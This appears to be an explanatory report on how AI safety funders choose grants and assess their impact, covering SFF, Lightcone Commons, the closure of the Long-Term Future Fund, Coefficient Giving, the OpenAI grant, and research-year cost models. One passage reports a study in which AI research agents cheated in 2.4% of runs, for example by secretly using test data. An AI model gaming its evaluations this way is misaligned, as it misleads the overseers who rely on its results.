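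Ethan Ashkie runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that organises the process. He replied that recommenders had to form an opinion on only 50 of the roughly 200 applications, and that speculators had approved more than $8 million in faster grants during April and May. The company attributed the workload to the increase from about 120 applications the year before. It also checked its edit log for the critic's missing notes and found four damaged ones.

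Mowshowitz thought the criticisms were valid and said the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications, though he remained positive overall. The critic also thought the final decisions were moderately good, probably achieving more than half of what a better system could with the same money. That estimate is a guess, but losing even a quarter of the value of a $63 million round would be equivalent to losing almost $16 million.

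The most serious complaint was that SFF introduced policies during the round to limit the share of money going to advocacy. In September, Ashkie acknowledged that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty", delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company said it did not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. A donor is entitled to that preference, but applicants and recommenders needed to know about it before they started work.

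SFF withdrew a recommendation three days after announcing the results. It was for an individual researcher, for whom losing a grant can mean losing a salary. An SFF recommendation is therefore closer to a pledge than to a signed grant. In 2025, $9.7 million of the $34.3 million SFF recommended also depended on recipients raising matching funds from other donors.

### Lightcone Commons and the end of the Long-Term Future Fund

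Oliver Habryka, who helped develop SFF's software, designed Lightcone Commons to keep the S-process while removing much of the work around it. According to Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), evaluators can skip applications on subjects they don't know. The application form has four required sections. Any donor who expects to give at least $50,000 can join, choose which evaluators to follow and leave before the round closes.

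When several donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose two donors have equal budgets, and the first would fund a project up to $100,000 and the second up to $150,000. They pay $50,000 each towards the first $100,000, and the second donor covers the remaining $50,000.

Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2% of the money that donors direct through them. At that rate, evaluators would earn up to $900,000 from a $45 million round, though large donors get a discount. The fee rewards evaluators for earning donors' trust, but it could also reward them for sounding more certain than they are.

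Nobody can veto a grant on the platform. This protects unpopular ideas and avoids SFF's argument over advocacy. But it also lets a single donor fund a harmful project, even if every evaluator warns against it. The ARM Fund, which screens for harm when it makes its own grants, is one of the donors in the first round.

It is too early to say whether the new system is faster. Habryka planned to announce the first recommendations around 22 October. By 1 November the platform had published no results, although one recipient, the forecasting site Manifold Markets, said it had been awarded $275,000. Lightcone Commons now hopes to run a round every month.

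Some of the first round's money comes from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which was for years the best-known funder for individuals with small projects. When it started in 2017, few others made such grants. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) gives several reasons why the fund closed. Other funders now run large programmes for the same applicants, and its managers had other work that seemed more valuable. Grants to individuals, companies and policy-adjacent projects also created legal and reputational risks for the charity that housed the fund.

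The fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers are sending about $2.8 million to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Habryka was a manager of the old fund and founded Lightcone Commons, so the platform waived its fees on this money. A reader pointed out that the fees were a smaller problem than personal ties, because in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

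The managers did not pass on the old fund's name, because they thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, reached a similar conclusion in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). It had evaluated the old fund but decided it could not rely on that evaluation to judge the new one. If choosing grants well depends this heavily on individuals, a funder's reputation can become outdated whenever its staff change.

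### Speed and scrutiny at Coefficient

Coefficient Giving has also tried to make decisions faster. It reports that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It has shortened investigations and cut steps that caused delays, particularly for grants clearly above its usual standard. For example, it approved funding for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute in 12 days.

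Funders have a good reason to use fewer reviewers. If each reviewer independently notices 70% of serious problems, two catch 91% and three catch 97%, so the third adds only six percentage points and may add weeks of waiting. But colleagues are not independent, since they talk to the same people and share assumptions about AI. A third reviewer from the same office might add almost nothing, while one from outside could add a good deal.

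How quickly funders can safely decide also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A reader of Coefficient's recruitment appeal cited its 2017 grant to OpenAI as one that looks bad in hindsight. The grant helped a young organisation that is now one of the companies whose products worry safety funders. It is hard to know whether Coefficient would have foreseen this if it had investigated for longer.

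When scrutiny is limited, a funder can pay in stages. Coefficient made part of its grant to Resolution conditional, and it called the $10 million for Tsimerman an initial grant. Staged payment works well when the main danger is wasted money, but it offers less protection against a project that does harm early, for example by publishing a dangerous method.

### Are grantmakers the bottleneck?

In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient urged people to apply for grantmaking jobs. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but most of the money was held up because very few people could find and check opportunities. He estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and might direct over $100 million. If Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, that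 money would usually go unspent for another year.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has been an SFF recommender, was unconvinced. He named five established organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million:

- Palisade Research and Apollo Research, which study dangerous behaviour in AI systems
- METR, which measures what AI systems can do
- MATS, the research fellowship
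- Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI

Alexander asked why these groups still needed funding if money was plentiful and only grantmakers were scarce. SFF recruits part-time recommenders, who spend a month or two choosing grants worth millions of dollars. If that works, Coefficient could do the same, but if grantmaking is too difficult for part-timers, SFF may be doing more harm than good and ought to stop.

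Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

- It wants other donors, and money from outside Coefficient is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- Coefficient funded it recently and cannot check every few months whether it needs more.
- It is waiting for an investigation that nobody has time to do.

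He added that SFF mostly responds to applications, while many of Coefficient's new staff would develop strategy and recruit founders, which takes more time and knowledge. He also knew things about some SFF grantees that made him less optimistic about them.

Only the last two of the four reasons describe a shortage of grantmakers. Hiring more staff at Coefficient would not find a second donor for an organisation that needs one, or get funding for an organisation that falls below the standard. Muehlhauser's reply supports hiring people to create new organisations more than it supports the claim that known groups lack money because nobody can assess them. His remark about private information also suggests a cheaper improvement, which another reader proposed. Coefficient could tell SFF which of the four reasons applies to each applicant, if the applicant agrees.

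According to the announcement of the Long-Term Future Fund's closure, however, evaluators' hours were probably not the main limit, and the field was worse at noticing important ideas that others had overlooked. Full-time grantmakers spend little time running organisations or doing research, which makes it hard for them to develop deep views of their own. The old fund therefore relied on people who did such work for most of the week and made grants in the remaining time. But busy part-timers can be slow, and they may have to judge their own competitors.

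Coefficient's grantmakers have a heavy workload. Manifund counted 43 people on Coefficient's AI grantmaking teams, so each would handle about $23 million on average if Coefficient commits $1 billion this year. In September, Coefficient still described staff time as its main constraint, but by mid-October its careers page listed no open positions and invited only general expressions of interest.

### What older foundations do differently

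The former head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, argued in June 2025 that AI safety funders should learn from older foundations. A check of staff backgrounds at five funders found that nobody working on AI safety grants had been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. None of the five had explained to the group in detail how it weighed the group's application.

The former head had previously helped run competitions for public money to house homeless people. Applicants could read the scoring rules in advance. A programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be counted, and the final ranking was public.

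Scoring applications against written criteria would require AI safety funders to decide what they value and make it harder for them to favour friends without noticing. Grantmakers could still overrule the score if they explained why. Coefficient published criteria for AI governance grants, such as an applicant's track record and strategic judgement, but it weighed them together without assigning points.

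Several funders had turned down the Center for AI Policy and it had run out of money, so its former head had reason to think the way funders choose grants was flawed, but the argument still deserves an answer. One grantmaker objected that if advocates earned points for meeting with Congress, they would arrange hundreds of useless meetings. A fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria, but this is wrong because many foundations publish theirs.

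A better objection is that points suit goals whose results people can count. An apartment is useful to someone without a home, whereas an AI policy paper may have no effect for years and then matter a great deal. Adding up points also tends to reward proposals that are fairly good in every respect, which conflicts with hits-based giving. Funders could avoid this problem by adopting only the more modest parts of the method, such as recording the main reason for each decision and a prediction of what the grant will achieve, and telling unsuccessful applicants at least the reason.

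### Can experts recognise good research in advance?

All these methods depend on someone being able to tell a promising project from a weak one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this for safety research, and also measured how far human experts agree. Experienced researchers compared proposals for AI safety experiments, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test kept only the judgements they were strongly confident in, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

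Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match the preferred choice in 77% of the pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it in 60%, and random guessing would match it in 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

The test may understate what both people and models can do. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model did little reasoning and could not search the web. A grantmaker would normally take longer, speak to the applicants and look at their earlier work. On the other hand, the test left out pairs that experts felt unsure about, which are common in real funding decisions.

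The 77% agreement shows that experts share some sense of what good research looks like. But a different expert would reverse nearly a quarter of even these relatively clear choices, so whether a proposal gets funded can depend on who reads it. This is a reason to keep several funders with separate staff, and to let rejected applicants apply to another funder that hasn't seen the first one's opinion.

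*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes an AI model trained to predict which papers other scientists will cite. It reports that the model's predictions carried over to later years and to fields it had not seen in training. The model could help a funder who wants to support influential research. But citations are a poor guide to safety, because a paper that makes AI more capable may be cited far more than one that makes it less dangerous.

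AI has also made it harder to judge an application by how well it reads. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts blindly compared AI-written research proposals with recent human papers. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in likelihood of success. A grantmaker with 20 seconds per application will mostly see the presentation. Project Tailwind discards submissions that appear to be AI-generated, but this may also exclude good founders who used a chatbot to tidy up their English.

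For now, AI is better suited to preparing funding decisions than to making them. It can find an applicant's earlier work, check a budget or spot that two groups are proposing the same project. Summaries need more care, because a recommender who reads only the summary won't see what it left out. Even a model that agreed with experts on every comparison would not settle which research to fund, because it would also repeat their mistakes.

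## Why is it hard to tell whether a grant reduced AI risk?

A charity that distributes bednets can count the nets it hands out and visit homes months later to see who sleeps under them. It also knows roughly how much nets reduce child deaths, because researchers have given nets to randomly chosen villages and compared child deaths there with those in villages without nets. Malaria is common enough for such a trial to detect a difference within a few years.

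Nobody can run that kind of trial on an AI catastrophe, and this is only one of several obstacles to judging a grant.

### Disasters that do not happen

The work of the Nunn-Lugar programme, which grew out of foundation-funded research on Soviet nuclear weapons, is unusually well documented. Besides the 7,616 warheads, it had eliminated 926 intercontinental missiles by 2013. But its main purpose was to keep weapons away from terrorists and hostile states. Open Philanthropy quotes a warning from Dick Cheney, then US defence secretary, that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their arsenal, they could lose as many as 250 weapons. No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb since, but nobody knows whether any would have without the programme.

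Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that grants reduced AI risk. If grants halve the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe rises from about 90% to 95%, so a decade without one is almost as likely if the grants did nothing.

It is hardest to tell whether a grant reduced risk when it targets rare, extreme events, which are what most AI safety funders care about most. Frequent harms are easier to study. For example, a donor who protects 500 hospitals against hackers can compare break-ins there with break-ins at similar hospitals the grant didn't cover.

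### What would have happened anyway?

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the second. Open Philanthropy faced this problem when it gave $3 million to campaigns against battery cages. More than 200 American companies promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, a change that would affect around 225 million birds, but some had made the promise before the money arrived. Davis (2018) conceded in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* that much or all of the success may have been inevitable after those early promises.

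If a foundation had not made an AI grant, another donor might have funded the same team, or another team might have done the same work a few months later. The grant could still have been useful. If another donor would have stepped in, the grant freed that donor's money for other uses and deserves credit for whatever the money paid for instead. The original funder will probably never find out what that was.

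### Several groups, one law

In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which sets safety and transparency requirements for developers of advanced AI. Accounts of who deserves the credit differ:

- An analysis by the California State Assembly lists three sponsoring groups (Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) and a large coalition of supporters that included Anthropic.
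- According to Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), the sponsors led the campaign together with Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author.
- Bruce Reed of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, in a statement released through the California State Senate, gave great credit to Wiener and a working group set up by the governor.
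- A newsletter from Project Liberty, a technology advocacy organisation, picked out Encode and another group, the Transparency Coalition.

All of these accounts could be right. If the bill needed all three sponsors, each can truthfully claim that the law would not exist without its work, and a donor who adds up the claims will count the same law three times. If any two sponsors would have been enough, no single group was necessary, even though the law depended on their combined work. A donor who funded all three can avoid this problem by judging the campaign as a whole, but still has to share the credit with Wiener, the governor and everyone else who helped.

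Counting the law as one success also overlooks how the bill changed before it passed. Amendments listed in the Assembly's analysis cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An advocacy group might deserve credit for helping the bill pass or blame for not preventing it from being weakened.

### Results that come late

In 2016 Open Philanthropy supported a scheme to find seasonal farm work in the United States for 150 Haitians. Only 58 found work, which was largely why Open Philanthropy did not renew the grant. Two of the farms then obtained visas for 59 Haitian workers without the funder's help. Davis acknowledged that the funder might have stopped too early, or that its grant might already have provided the help that was essential.

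AI research is also hard to judge because the systems it studies soon go out of use. The hacking test Cybench was informative about the best models for only about 20 months. Researchers who spend two years studying how one model deceives people may publish after its developer has withdrawn it. Their work will then matter only if the method or the finding carries over to newer models, and establishing that could take several more years.

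Funders often have to decide before they know the results. The MacArthur Foundation wanted an international agreement on weapons-usable nuclear material by 2030. In 2021 it saw no clear path to its goals and decided to end its nuclear grantmaking in 2023, according to its *Hard choices and inspiring creativity*. Yet the review reported in its *Impactful grantees and political conditions* found that its grantees were having a deep effect on the field. It also found that success depended partly on politics, which makes it hard to tell a bad plan from a good one held back by political conditions.

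### Grantees who report on themselves

The people who know most about a grant are usually its recipients, who have a reason to present the results favourably because they want more funding. Even a formal evaluation may depend heavily on them. An evaluation of the Hewlett Foundation's nuclear security programme, for example, drew on 720 reports by grantees and programme officers, and on 35 interviews with a group that included grantees and foundation staff.

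Such reports can be accurate and still mislead. An adviser to wealthy donors described a grantee that presented its 20 policy recommendations as a success but, when pressed, said that only a fifth of them had led to any action. Another organisation reported that someone it had placed in government had written the memo that the US National Security Council received on an AI safety decision. About a week before the organisation reported this, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite of what it recommended.

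Grantees may also claim too little credit. A group that helped write a senator's bill may keep quiet about it, because it could lose the senator's trust by claiming credit in public.

### When success might do harm

Even a donor who could prove that a grant led to a new law might not know whether the law made anyone safer. This problem is called sign uncertainty, or not knowing whether achieving a goal would make the world better or worse.

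Open Philanthropy was unsure whether a change would help or harm more often in AI governance than in some of its other work. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger or give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might ease political conflict by making everyone richer, or leave too little time to make the systems safe.

Open Philanthropy illustrates the cost of this uncertainty with two imaginary grants of $1 million, measured in units of social benefit:

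| | Grant that can only fail | Grant that can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of gaining 100 units | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of no effect | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of losing 100 units | 0% | 20% |
| Average result | 40 units | 20 units |
| Cost per unit | $25,000 | $50,000 |

The risky grant is twice as likely to help as to harm, but each unit of benefit costs twice as much. If its chance of doing harm rose to 40%, its average benefit would be zero. A funder who practices hits-based giving can therefore accept many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do harm.

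Evidence that a grant influenced a policy does not show whether the policy reduced AI risk. RAND, for example, says it informed chip export controls. Those controls might slow a dangerous rival, or they might push it to build its own chips and make it less willing to cooperate on safety. Measuring RAND's influence more precisely would not show which effect is larger.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

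In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended granting OpenAI $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the main benefits would come from this partnership rather than from the work the money paid for.

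OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a larger partnership. It argued that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important and have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage alignment research and the study of future policy problems.

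Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become important, but its influence over OpenAI did not last. In 2019, after setting up its for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft, as AI Central's *A Billion-Dollar Myth* recounts. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021.

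On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to a law journal article by Fan and Nguyen, the board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned within days, and Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley left the board. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024), Toner and McCauley concluded that OpenAI's attempt to govern itself had not worked.

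Some people objected to the grant long before that. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that OpenAI mainly gained the endorsement of a funder concerned about AI risk. Later critics added that this endorsement had encouraged safety-minded people to work at OpenAI, and that the money had helped it make AI more capable. One estimated that $30 million could have funded an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about a decade.

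Karnofsky defended the grant in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, a January 2023 conversation with Patel. He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place, and that having a part in its early decisions had been valuable.

How much the money itself mattered depends on what it is compared with. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*, OpenAI has raised well over $100 billion from investors since it launched ChatGPT. That is more than 3,000 times the size of the grant, but the grant's $10 million a year was about a third of what OpenAI spent in 2017 and a fifth of what it spent in 2018.

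One defender, who had reviewed messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky, thought that without the grant OpenAI would have raised its next funding round sooner or asked its original donors for more. If so, the grant might even have delayed the arrival of investors. But the original donors were not a dependable alternative, since Elon Musk had pledged $1 billion and gave about $38 million.

Opinions of the grant have changed with the news. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to alignment research, and one commenter concluded that the grant had been worthwhile. Another still considered it a good bet the day after Altman's dismissal that November, but a few days later the board seat looked nearly worthless. Someone who judged the grant by its results could have reached opposite conclusions within the same month.

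The two sides also disagree about how to weigh safety against speed. One defender imagined that the grant had made the AI race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, and called that an amazingly good trade. A critic replied that a speed-up of 0.1% would probably do more harm than the extra focus would do good, but was unsure. Nothing that has happened since 2017 shows how large a speed-up would outweigh a given increase in focus on alignment.

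Later events count against the hope that a board seat would bring lasting influence. But they cannot show what OpenAI would have become without Karnofsky, and much of what boards discuss is confidential. A bad result does not prove that the decision was bad. The fairest criticisms are those that people could have made in 2017. Open Philanthropy had close personal ties to the organisation it was judging, and its published case did not explain who would continue Karnofsky's work on the board after he left.

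### Twenty failures teach very little

A funder's whole record, like a single disputed grant, can be hard to judge. In the earlier example of hits-based giving, a funder that made 20 grants, each with a 5% chance of success, had a 36% chance of no successes. A funder half as good, with a 2.5% chance per grant, would have a 60% chance of none.

Suppose an observer initially thinks a funder is equally likely to be the better or the worse of these two. If all 20 grants fail, the odds that it is the better funder fall from 1 to about 0.6 (36 divided by 60), so the observer's confidence that it is the better one drops only from 50% to 37%.

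A single success would be weak evidence too. It would raise the odds that a funder is the better one by a factor of only about 1.2, because the worse funder often has one success by chance. Even if the two funders each make 100 grants, there is a 23% chance that the better one has no more successes than the other.

Real funders learn even more slowly than this, because the calculation assumes that everyone recognises a success and that grants succeed or fail independently. If a funder is wrong about how AI will develop, many of its grants may fail for the same reason, and it then learns less from 20 failures than it would if they were independent.

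Open Philanthropy originally expected to review each grant in depth, but by 2018 it had found that tracking individual grants closely was not very informative. Davis described a switch to informal calls with grantees about every six months. Davis argued that if a grant with a 50% chance of working fails, the failure should not necessarily change how the funder thinks. Staff still scored their own predictions when a grant came up for renewal.

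That is sensible for final results, but an evaluator can learn faster from intermediate steps because they succeed more often. Suppose a good funder's grantees reach 60% of their milestones and a poor funder's reach 40%. If a funder's grantees reach 12 milestones out of 20, the odds that it is the good funder rise fivefold. This is useful only if the milestones are related to reducing risk.

### What nobody asked

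Donors can't know some facts about a grant, and they lack others only because nobody asked. Comparing bednets with a campaign for an AI safety law helps to separate these two kinds of missing facts.

| Question | Bednets | Campaign for an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Did the grantee do the work? | Count the nets | Check its drafts and meetings |
| Did the work have its first intended effect? | See who sleeps under a net | Compare the law with the group's draft, and ask legislators' staff |
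| Does that effect reduce harm? | Use the results of randomised trials | Rely mostly on judgement |
| Would it have happened anyway? | Ask whether a government or another donor would have supplied nets | Ask other campaigners and the bill's author, who may not know |

Bednet donors have a large advantage over donors to AI campaigns only in judging whether harm fell. Both have to guess what would have happened without their money, and donors to an AI campaign can check its work and first effects almost as easily as bednet donors can check theirs. Asking what the administration had decided would have shown that the National Security Council example was weak.

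Open Philanthropy first funded a US study panel on biodefence in 2015. It believed that the panel's report, which made 33 recommendations, had influenced a defence law, and members of Congress had referred to the report in hearings. This was enough for Open Philanthropy to renew its support, though it could not show how many people the recommendations would save in a pandemic.

Open Philanthropy wrote down questions about the OpenAI grant in advance. It wanted to know whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still a leading AI research group, and how far the two organizations agreed about the risks. It planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years. Karnofsky and his colleagues could answer all of these questions by 2020, even though they could not know whether the grant had made a catastrophe less likely.

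## What methods have been used to judge impact, and what did they find?

Nobody can count the catastrophes that a grant prevented, so evaluators look for earlier signs of success, such as new research, career changes or laws. Most of their studies are small.

### Counting research years

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety commissioned one of the most detailed models of impact. It compares programmes by how much useful research they lead to, measured in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done today by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems hard to fool.

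Few researchers match that description exactly, so the model adjusts for the differences:

- **Role:** a professor's time counts 10 times as much as a scientist's, and an engineer's or PhD student's a tenth as much.
- **Ability:** an unusually productive scientist can count as 10 average ones.
- **Relevance:** work on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, counts 10 times as much as adversarial robustness. Some topics count for nothing.
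- **Date:** research done a year from now counts for 20% less than research done today.

The model multiplies these weights for each year of a participant's career and adds up the years. It also allows for lower productivity early on and for the chance that the person leaves AI research. The score is then:

(expected QARYs with the programme − expected QARYs without it) ÷ cost in millions of dollars

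*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives a simple example in which a $200,000 programme supports 10 undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a scientist who works on adversarial robustness for 58 years. Without the programme, they would all choose irrelevant topics. If later work is not discounted, each student adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

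Among the real programmes, a social event at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, scored highest. The Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme with a scholarship for high-school students, scored lowest.

| | Conference social | Atlas Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5,200 | $9 million |
| QARYs from a simple count of participants | 180 | 130 |
| After adjusting for likely careers and roles | 400 | 350 |
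| After adjusting for ability and relevance | 2,100 | 3,100 |
| After adjusting for productivity, people leaving AI, and date | 150 | 43 |
| QARYs per $1 million | About 29,000 | 4.7 |

Cost explains most of the gap. The social event cost about $15 per person, while the model's figures imply roughly $80,000 per Atlas student. Atlas led on total QARYs after the adjustment for ability and relevance, but the last adjustment divided its total by 72 and the social event's by only 14, because high-school students start doing research much later.

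At a discount rate of 20% a year, research done eight years from now is worth about 17% as much as research done today (0.8^8), so one research year today is worth about six in eight years' time, roughly when a student halfway through university would finish a PhD. The modellers argue that early researchers shape a young field more than later ones do. Others think the best safety work will need more advanced models. If research instead became 20% more valuable with each year of delay, one research year today would be worth only 0.23 of a year in eight years' time.

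The social's score also depends on a guess that the event would make attendees' later research very slightly more relevant. If the event changed nobody's research, the score would be zero. The guess came from staff and people who run such programmes, not from records of what attendees went on to study. Even if it is right, a funder could not expect the same return from each of 1,700 similar socials, which would cost $9 million in total.

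The modellers called their inputs "first-pass guesses" and had not discussed the Atlas figures with its main organisers. They also left out any benefit to Atlas students beyond technical safety research. One of the Center's own courses, by then discontinued, scored only 19 per million, so the modellers did not simply favour the Center. But the model assigns no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, so a funder cannot use it to choose between a research fellowship and a policy campaign.

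### What is a research year worth when AI does research?

The model dates from a time when people did nearly all AI safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems that already had good tests, such as deception and flattery. The agents worked for up to 48 hours, reading earlier work, proposing a training method, trying it on a small model and using the score to plan the next attempt.

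For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, a year of research (2,000 hours) would cost about $8,000 with an agent and $300,000 with a person, not counting the cost of chips.

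The contest favoured the agents because people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead was luck. The agents needed supervision, because 2.4% of their 1,601 runs involved cheating, such as secretly using test data.

The QARY model has no weight for an AI agent. If an agent counts as an average scientist working on a topic of average relevance, $1 million buys 125 QARYs, close to the model's score for a university student group. If it counts as an engineer, the same money buys 12.5. Neither weight seems right, because an agent can be excellent at improving a test score but poor at deciding what to test. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the tests and refine the methods that agents find. A funder who still counts research years should therefore give more weight to people who can do this work, and be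 less confident that the research a student does eight years from now will be scarce.

### Asking experts to compare grants

Comparing two grants may be easier than estimating the value of either one. In 2022, Nuño Sempere asked six researchers to estimate the relative value of the nine grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce AI risk (*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*). He chose people he trusted who already knew something about the grants.

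1. Participants used an app to say how many times more valuable one grant was than another.
2. They compared the grants again using a tree, which linked each one to a reference grant and eventually to a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.
3. They looked at both sets of answers and made a best guess.
4. They discussed the grants for an hour and revised their guesses.

Before the discussion, one researcher attributed 71% of the total value to a single $429,770 grant for research on the global politics of AI at Oxford University. That grant was about 11% of the money in the eight grants whose sizes Sempere lists. Several other researchers also attributed most of the value to one grant, and the group considered some grants nearly worthless.

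After the discussion, the six gave these ranges for one grant, on a scale where all nine together were worth about 100:

- 0.1 to 1,000
- 48 to 90
- −16 to 54
- 41 to 124
- 23 to 233
- 20 to 180

All six ranges include the values from 48 to 54, and Sempere concluded that the researchers mostly agreed. But a range from 0.1 to 1,000 is compatible with almost any opinion, and one researcher thought the grant might have done harm. The researchers could also have deferred to a confident colleague during the discussion. Before the discussion, a researcher's ranges for the same grant under the two methods often did not overlap.

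The exercise took 20 to 40 hours. Sempere calculated that the equivalent of half to two full-time staff could cover 300 to 1,000 grants a year this way. He thought the method could reveal disagreements quickly, but for important decisions he recommended estimating each step by which a grant might reduce risk.

Sempere tried this for the Oxford group. He estimated a 12% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it. He guessed that the group's work raised the chance of a good outcome in that case from 50% to 55%. Multiplying the three probabilities by this 5-point increase gives a risk reduction of 0.16 percentage points. Sempere got 0.08, apparently because he also multiplied by the original 50%. When he replaced the single figures with ranges, he got 0.52.

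Sempere wrote down every step, so a reader can find the mistake, whereas nobody can check why a researcher chose 71%. The weakest step is the increase from 50% to 55%, which Sempere made mostly because Allan Dafoe, a leading researcher from the group, had taken a senior job at DeepMind.

### Tracking what became of grantees

Evaluators can also check what participants did a few years later. AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks, paid the consultancy Arb Research to do this. For *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin searched for publications by 101 people from three online camps. Of these, 21 had published on AI for the first time afterwards, not counting work from the camp itself. Eight of the 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields and had plausibly changed career.

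Holton and Yagudin concluded that 5–10% of participants become safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. With budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 per 100 people, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000, with a likely range of $12,000–30,000. This does not include funding the researcher's later work. They estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund typically spent $80,000 to support a safety researcher for a year.

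Their survey is weaker evidence. Four of 24 respondents (17%) said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If none of the non-respondents would have said the same, the share falls to 1.6% of 249 people. The search for publications avoids this problem, but it misses people who work in policy or do not publish, and it cannot show whether the eight would have entered the field another way. Two of Arb's directors had attended the camp, though the lead investigator had no connection with it.

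Replying to a reader, one of the assessment's authors converted the result into QARYs by assuming that each researcher costs $30,000 and works for 10 years, which gives 333 QARYs per million dollars. A critic objected that if future work is discounted at 20% a year, even an endless career is worth only five years of research done today. The author then counted 10 consecutive years as about 4.5, guessed that half the recruits would become scientists, and ignored the engineers. This cut the score to about 75, and a three-year delay before the recruits started would halve it again. Together, these changes in assumptions would lower the camp's score by almost 90%.

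Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, used a quicker method, searching online for the results of 23 grants, worth $803,650, at least two years after the fund made them.

| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
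| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. Sempere could not judge six others, which account for 36% of the money. If he had been able to, the share of grants that met or beat expectations could have been anywhere from 48% to 74%. A lack of visible results was a poor sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

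Sempere published two of his assessments and kept the rest private, partly because a mistaken public verdict could hurt an individual researcher. One covers $39,000 in funding for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The average views on his videos rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere counted this as a success but acknowledged that views do not show whether anyone became a researcher or a donor.

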